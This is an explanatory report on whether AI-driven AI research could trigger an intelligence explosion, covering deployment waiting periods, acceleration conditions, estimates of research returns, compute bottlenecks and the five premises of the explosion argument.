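| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
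| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

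Lifland's figures are medians of a wide range of possible outcomes, and the figures for waiting periods assume that companies maintain those periods throughout the acceleration. All the estimates come from one model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic continued its research. Its staff and agents can keep finding better training methods, so the run can use six more weeks of ideas when it starts in January. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but still expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it.

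Research also continues during a waiting period, with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.2 times as fast. The work done in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by only 2.3 days. This delay recurs with every new model and grows if each one is a bigger improvement on the last. Häggström instead assumes no progress during the wait. With six more generations of models before people lose control, the total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days, which Häggström considers absurdly little.

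The training delay had purposes besides postponing dangerous capabilities, so two to three days doesn't fully measure its value. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the model's weights even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. It's harder to tell whether the alignment work will succeed, and Anthropic both sets the standard and judges when it has met it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

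People disagree about the decisions mostly because they disagree about what Anthropic should be trying to do, so a better estimate of the delay would not make Amodei, Häggström and Lifland agree. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he thinks that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for a deal with China, and to resume slowly if the negotiations fail.

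*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 AI company employees, says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. One such tool would be a way to check that a competitor has really slowed down.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how a law could do this. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and later rise to 90. The developer could continue to train the model in the meantime, because a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing and would let untried improvements pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one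 version early to deal with a specific incident.

A hash lets the auditor confirm which version the developer tested. It can't show whether someone is secretly using a copy for research, so the auditor would also need to see what runs on the company's chips.

A law would be harder to abandon than a company's promise. Anthropic can end its 14-day wait as easily as it began it, and can rewrite the policy that contains its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Competitors have more reason to trust a rule that none of them can change alone. But a legislature might take years to correct a waiting period that proved too short, while new models arrive every few months. Amodei's proposal therefore includes a rule of change that would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially without a new law.

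## When a loop speeds up and when it fades

Waiting periods and slow factories lengthen each cycle of an improvement loop, but whether the cycles get faster depends on two opposing effects. Better AI systems get more research done, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. A short calculation can show which effect is stronger.

### The acceleration condition

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% more wheat raises the farmer's profit by 2%, then 1% more fertiliser raises it by 0.6%.

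Cunningham and colleagues start from the Jones model of research, treat algorithmic efficiency as the stock of knowledge, and let AI systems do research alongside people. They hold staff and chips fixed. Existing efficiency then affects further progress in two ways. The direct effect is that methods researchers have already found make new ones easier or harder to find. The other effect runs through AI capability, because more efficient training produces a better model, which helps to find more improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if:

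direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on progress) > 1

Each of these effects is an elasticity. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is a year's improvement in efficiency divided by the current level of efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1% and the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.4 for the direct effect, 0.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability and 0.8 for the effect of capability on progress. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement grows 1.74-fold, so growth of 50% a year falls to about 44%. The loop is fading, although efficiency keeps rising. If models then become better researchers and the elasticity of progress to capability rises to 1.4, the sum becomes 1.1, and the next doubling raises the growth rate.

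### Each doubling compared with the last

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research it gets done. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
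2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, AI does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last but takes 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

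| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 |

This test is equivalent to the sum of elasticities, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does. In the Jones model, r is λ/β, where λ measures the benefit of adding researchers and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The table assumes that λ is 1, so twice as many AI researchers find twice as much. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, an r of 1.5 still produces acceleration, but each doubling is only 11% shorter than the last, compared with 21% in the table.

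### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which compares research effort with progress in five kinds of software. It estimates r at 0.825 for computer chess, which had the best data. For the others, it gives ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to these figures.

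| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 1.16 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.16 to 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 2.26 to 0.60 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.86 to 0.55 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 0.25 to 3.10 | 8.5 to 0.63 |

Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The other ranges are consistent with either a loop that keeps accelerating or one that fades, sometimes very quickly.

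Even the chess estimate is weaker than it looks. The link between research effort and progress is statistically significant, but Erdil and colleagues could not correct for the effects progress can have on research effort, such as attracting more programmers when it is rapid. They also warn that the easiest method, dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of research, probably overstates the returns in chess by a lot.

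Later studies add less new data than their number suggests. Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes its r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues. At that value, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Agreement between these papers is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1.

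Predicting how far an acceleration would go also takes more than r. Davidson and Houlden include three other quantities in their model: how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far software is from its limits, and how much AI researchers get in each other's way as more are added. They guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

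Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence for r above 1 is suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. Historical data can't easily separate the effect of more researchers from that of more chips, since AI companies added both at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive with people and cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be for the company to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

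One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article would rather study which real research tasks AI still can't do, and why. Both this and experiments with today's agents seem necessary, because the experiments can measure the return to the work agents do now but can't show what happens when agents take over a different kind of work.

### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from three steps:

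1. **Return to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, counting both people and chips, also triples. That makes r equal to 1.
2. **Effect of efficiency on capability.** Among past models, a doubling of effective compute corresponds to a rise of about 4.5 points on the index.
3. **Effect of capability on research.** With r at 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research. A rise of 4.5 points therefore has to double research productivity to keep the pace from falling, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

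For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The company would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The observed figure of 9% covers a longer period. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded.

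That is probably too high. Even if staff did get four times as much done, Greenblatt's labour elasticity of 0.55 implies that research would speed up only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which the 9% figure would exceed. They also cite an estimate of 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale, which would lower r to about 0.83 and raise the threshold to about 18%. Research effort might also be more than tripling each year, in which case r is lower than it appears unless progress is faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

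### What METR's finding adds

Seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A loop below the threshold could also have produced this speedup, because such a loop can multiply growth that comes from outside it, and Anthropic was still hiring and adding chips.

A loop with 9% per point against a threshold of 15% has a strength of 0.6. If hiring and new chips alone would raise efficiency by one unit a year, the resulting models would help with research and add another 0.6 units, those improved models would add 0.36, and so on. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units a year. Algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast as without AI, for as long as staff and chips kept growing at the same rate. If that growth stopped, progress would gradually slow.

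Cotra calculated that doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which a loop with a strength between 0.5 and 0.67 can achieve. An even weaker loop might be enough, because growth in training computation also makes models better at research. METR's finding is therefore what one would expect from a fairly strong loop that still can't sustain its own acceleration.

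The finding counts against the lowest estimates. At 5% per point, the loop's strength would be about a third and algorithms would improve only about 1.5 times as fast, too little to double the overall pace unless something else helped. The finding is also consistent with a rising gain per point. If the fourfold gain were made up of a 1.5-fold gain over the first eight points and a 2.7-fold gain over the next eight, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent figure would be 13%, much closer to the threshold.

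According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The best test of compounding would be whether the pace kept rising after growth in staff and chips slowed.

### Growth spurts

A loop can exceed the threshold for a while and then fall below it, because elasticities change as a system improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

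A loop can fade when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose that training a model takes 100 hours of computing, 50 for each of two processes, and that AI can speed up only the second. If AI repeatedly halves the time the second process takes, the total falls from 100 hours to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The first halving makes training 33% faster, the second 20% and the third 11%. The total cannot fall below 50 hours unless AI also speeds up the first process.

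A loop also fades when there is little room left for improvement. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster.

A METR experiment shows a spurt on a small scale. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, a task on which people have competed for some time. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is only a rough guide, but it fits what Cunningham calls an apple-picking model, in which agents quickly take the low fruit and have trouble reaching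 the rest.

A shortage of training computation could also end a spurt, because some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. In an extreme case, capability equals training computation times algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of computation. With 10 units of computation, capability rises until efficiency reaches 10, then stays at 100 even if the algorithms keep improving. Doubling computation to 20 units raises the limit to 400.

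Researchers, however, may have found methods for large runs because they expected more chips every year. If their supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past progress is therefore an uncertain guide to what they could achieve on fixed hardware.

### Ord on the time each trip takes

In the r = 1.5 row of the table of doubling times, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. This is the strict mathematical version of an intelligence explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Researchers who use such models generally assume that the formula will stop applying before that happens.

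Ord argues that even in theory this result is harder to get than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that every small gain improves the research immediately, but in a real AI loop somebody has to build and train the next system first. Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

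A loop can reach infinite growth in finite time only if its generation times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Times that start at 12 months and keep halving (12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on) add up to 24 months. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the times also shrink toward zero, but too slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Chips double in speed every two years, and AI running on them takes over the work of improving them. The AI then works twice as fast after each doubling, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, each doubling of the number of transistors has taken about 14% more research than the last, but adding that to the model only lengthens the total to about 4.7 years.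 The harder problem is that engineers have to build each generation of chips before the AI can run faster on them.

Some AI loops take seconds, as when an agent redesigns the program around a model. But that program is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects the gains from redesigning it to run out quickly. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

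If generation times reach a minimum, an intelligence explosion might have several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth may settle at a much higher steady rate. It slows when capability approaches a ceiling. For example, if each generation improves a system by 20%, cutting the generation time from 12 months to one raises yearly growth from 1.2-fold to 8.9-fold.

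Growth of this kind can still be dangerous. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

The choice of measure also matters. If a system makes mistakes less and less often on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes could go to infinity, but that would only mean it had become perfectly reliable at those tasks. It might still be unable to do other things that people can do.

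Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out infinite growth, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability. An elasticity above 1 is only limited evidence of an explosion. The comparison between 9% and 15% therefore measures the AI loop's recent strength, and can't be used to predict where the loop will end up. Ord suggests that companies should also report their generation times.

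### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (share of the gain that survives × potential gain in research productivity) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Suppose a small improvement in a model could make research 20% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people can't review all the AI's work or because good ideas never reach the next model. Over the same step, research gets 8% harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 20 ÷ 8 = 1.25, so small improvements lead to larger ones later. If research got 12% harder, the number would be 0.83 and the effect of each improvement would shrink from one cycle to the next. A company could raise the number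 without a more capable model by getting better at checking and using the ideas it already has.

In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be fast without amplification, and a loop's reproduction number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. This may be an example of fast progress without amplification, because a new method can raise the pace even if AI contributes little to the research.

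The delay between an improvement and the better research it makes possible limits how fast amplification can happen. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, a small lead can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the company does. With a three-month delay, the limit is about fivefold a year.

Burtsev simulated several cases in which research gets steadily harder as AI approaches the limits of current methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks.

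| Contribution of AI to AI research | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Weak, with the reproduction number always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate, with the number slightly above 1 for a while | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050 and had no direct measurements of the strength of the feedback. Comparing the rows is more useful. In the moderate case, the reproduction number falls below 1 again well before AGI, but the short period of amplification still brings superintelligence forward by about 71 years.

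Sharing between organisations can also push the reproduction number above 1. One laboratory might publish a better training method, a second might use it to build a better coding agent, and the first might then use that agent in its own research. Together they might sustain the amplification even if neither could alone, just as an infection that would die out within each household can spread through a town if the households mix.

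Burtsev compares three closed laboratories with an open network in which no member's own reproduction number reaches 1. The open network goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years with 20% less effort, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years. The strength of sharing is again an assumption, but the result means measurements inside one company could miss an acceleration across the field.

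### Two fading loops that accelerate together

The same can happen when different kinds of loop support each other. Suppose a software loop has a strength of 0.8 and a chip loop has a strength of 0.5, so each would fade alone. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of software progress by 0.4%, and a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of chip progress by 0.3%.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, two such loops accelerate together if the product of their shortfalls is less than the product of their effects on each other:

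(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) < 0.4 × 0.3

The left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.12, so the pair accelerates. To see why, suppose something outside the loops adds one percentage point to software growth. The software loop's own feedback turns this into 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 points. These add 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points to chip growth, which the chip loop doubles to 3. The chips then add 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points to software growth, more than the original point, and the process repeats. If the 0.3 were 0.2, the chips would add only 0.8 points and both loops would fade.

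Software and chips each help to improve the other, but nobody has measured these four numbers for real software and chips. Software contains two linked loops. Better training produces more capable models, and better methods for running them let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because agents gain so little from extra spending in the NanoGPT experiment.

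Revenue can also drive the loop, because better models earn more money, which buys chips to help train even better models. This can continue even if algorithms stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this process has already begun at the level of a single AI company.

Their calibration suggests how much revenue would have to contribute. If the software loop's strength is 0.6, the other loops have to supply more than 0.4. If spending on new chips rises in proportion to a company's income, and only the chips it uses for training count, each point on the capabilities index would have to raise income by a little over 6%. That doesn't seem out of reach, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. However, part of that growth comes from customers adopting models that already exist, and investors fund most of the companies' spending based on what they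 expect future models to earn. The loop could therefore run faster for a time than revenue alone would support, or stop if investors lost confidence.

This loop is much harder to find in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. An AI company can grow for a while by taking a larger share of what customers and investors already spend, but if its costs keep multiplying, it will eventually need the economy to grow too. Local opposition can also stop companies from turning money into computing power. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

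The condition for joined loops to accelerate doesn't determine how long the acceleration takes to build up. If the software loop needs the others in order to stay above the threshold, the pace will depend on how quickly people can build factories, data centres and power lines, at least until AI and robots can do much of that work.

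## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Factories and power lines take years to build, so most people who expect an intelligence explosion soon expect software to drive it. Their argument fills in the steps that Good left out, and it has five premises:

1. AI will be able to do every task that AI research needs.
2. Many copies of such an AI, working fast, will speed up progress even if chips are scarce.
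3. The returns to research will not fall too quickly.
4. AI software can improve a great deal before it reaches its limits.
5. Gains in AI research ability will carry over to other abilities.

Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five are true at 33%. But a premise can be partly true, which might be enough for a burst of very fast progress that later fades.

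### Premise 1: AI can do every task

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because researchers do nearly all of it on computers, many of the results can be measured, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff work. At Anthropic, the share of research and engineering that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to do many projects that take people months.

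The main objection is that research requires choosing problems and judging results, and AI agents did both badly in tests of open-ended research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* observes that models rarely produce the kind of insight that a brilliant researcher might spend months refining. Companies also have to divide their chips among rival projects, which takes argument and office politics as well as technical knowledge.

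Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 15 of whom distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would find it hard to pick the good ones. A PhD student said this might be so hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

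One reply is that models may learn to judge research the way they learned to write code. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Another reply is that people could continue to do these tasks without slowing research much, provided the tasks keep shrinking.

Suppose that only people can do a fifth of the work, and that AI does everything else instantly. Research then goes five times as fast. If better AI halves the share that only people can do, research goes ten times as fast, and if it halves the share again, 20 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process. In its equations, each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. The share never reaches zero, so how quickly research accelerates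 depends on how fast the share falls.

Evidence from 2026 has strengthened this premise more than any other, at least for work with a clear goal. There is much less evidence that AI can choose goals, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

### Premise 2: More researchers can make up for scarce chips

An AI company could run far more AI researchers than the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a human researcher a day. That implies 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and OpenAI could reach the full number only by taking those chips away from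 its customers.

These researchers would need to test their ideas with experiments, which also use chips. If a company's supply of chips is fixed, extra thinking has to substitute for extra experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, as with gas and electric heaters. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with lorries and drivers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

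Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research. If labour and experiments start out equally important, it is:

research effort = (½ × experiments^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of experiments times labour. Suppose AI increases a company's research labour a hundredfold while its computation for experiments stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and research effort rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 2. The table gives the results for other values of σ.

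| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Such a limit could arise in a laboratory where one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. Extra researchers could study each proposal before using chips to test it, catch bugs in advance and stop hopeless runs early. If they became perfect at this, every experiment would lead to an improvement and progress would be 20 times as fast. After that, progress could speed up further only with more chips or with experiments that need less computation.

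Complements therefore don't rule out a large speedup, but they make it very hard to sustain acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, progress with a fixed supply of chips can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one much easier. If discoveries did that, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

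They tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computation and researchers are substitutes, the companies should have used much more computation per researcher, and they did. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with 2.58% more computation per researcher.

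But an experiment that was large in 2014 would reveal little about the models of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

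The same 27 data points support opposite answers, and neither deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental computation, so they assumed that it was one third of training computation at every company in every year. This holds the number of leading-size experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. The true ratio may also be very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computation on experiments in 2024 and only 10% on final training runs. And when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, their first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and computation complements in both versions.

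### Small experiments and large models

The argument depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests a thousandth the size of a leading training run are reliable, researchers can run a thousand of them on the same chips instead of one full-size test. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published formulas for predicting the performance of large models from small ones. But their advice on how to divide computation between a bigger model and more data was wrong for large runs, partly because the models they tested were too small. Other researchers corrected it in 2022.

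*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, presents evidence that most past gains in training efficiency came from improvements that help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 and found that such improvements played a negligible part.

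Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements on small models and found that, together, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computation at one level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher one. They extrapolated a factor of about 350 for the training runs of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct.

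The Transformer's advantage grew from eightfold to about 350-fold because developers trained larger models, which required no new discovery. A company that stopped adding chips would keep its existing advantage but lose this source of growth. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to chips in ten years.

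The study's largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so its figure for 2023 depends on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything developers have invented since 2023. But one result gives some support to the argument for an explosion. Because the researchers compared several model sizes, they could see the Transformer's growing advantage even at this small scale. AI researchers could screen new ideas in the same way, although they might still miss an idea that works only in very large runs.

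Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. The method suits AI research because an agent can change a program and measure the result. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.

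Better data may also explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pretraining text to give only a one-time boost, but they think AI could keep producing new tasks for later training. If so, a shortage of data would slow progress in some abilities much more than in others.

METR's findings at Anthropic support the first half of this premise, that AI labour speeds up research, but they don't test the second half, because Anthropic kept adding chips.

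### Premise 3: The returns to research hold up

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI research are above 1, but their ranges extend well below it. Using estimates for three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

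The result also depends on λ, which measures the benefit of adding researchers. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.4, so twice as many researchers find 2.6 times as much. That would be surprising, because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and more than three and a half years if it were 0.5.

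A deeper problem is that researchers had more chips every year during the period the estimates cover, so r would probably be lower on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues accept this, but say the estimates also err in the other direction because they count researchers without considering how good they are. Even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If each new model is a better researcher and also takes less compute to run, research effort grows faster than the number of copies.

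The evidence from 2026 barely affects this premise. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but an explosion would require returns to hold up over many more doublings than METR could observe.

### Premise 4: There is plenty left to improve

Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI software is about 12 orders of magnitude from its physical limits. An intelligence explosion would close that gap quickly. If training now becomes four times as efficient each year, research ten times as fast would make it 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as efficient each year. At that pace, software would reach its limits in about two years.

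Researchers might also run out of ideas long before they reach a physical limit. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, 800 of whom look for small gains within current methods. Their work makes training about four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain might rise to 40-fold, but the essay calls this unlikely. It might only double to eightfold, or rise to 4.8-fold, if people are already finding most of the useful improvements. In the worst case, AI would only speed up the discovery of improvements people would have found anyway.

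The field's history gives this worry some support. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they reconstructed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the smaller improvements they tested raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Small gains might therefore run out unless somebody makes another discovery as important as the Transformer. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that current AI is especially good at exploiting existing methods and doubts that it will be as good at inventing fundamentally new ones.

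However, the other 200 researchers in the imaginary company are looking for new methods, and AI agents would let them try far more of their ideas. People have also made large discoveries since the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining computation, though these models cost more to run.

Fast progress in 2026 shows that there was room for improvement at the start of the year. It gives little information about how much remains, so this premise is about as uncertain as before.

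### Premise 5: Better AI research leads to better AI in general

An AI system could become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the self-improvement loop to continue.

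Suppose that the elasticities in the acceleration condition add up to 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the first number minus the second is above 1, and here it is 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 7%. The company would see an explosion on its internal tests while its customers saw progress slow down.

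This could happen if broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. For example, a program can time a million versions of a calculation to find the fastest, but it can't test that many ways of running a hospital.

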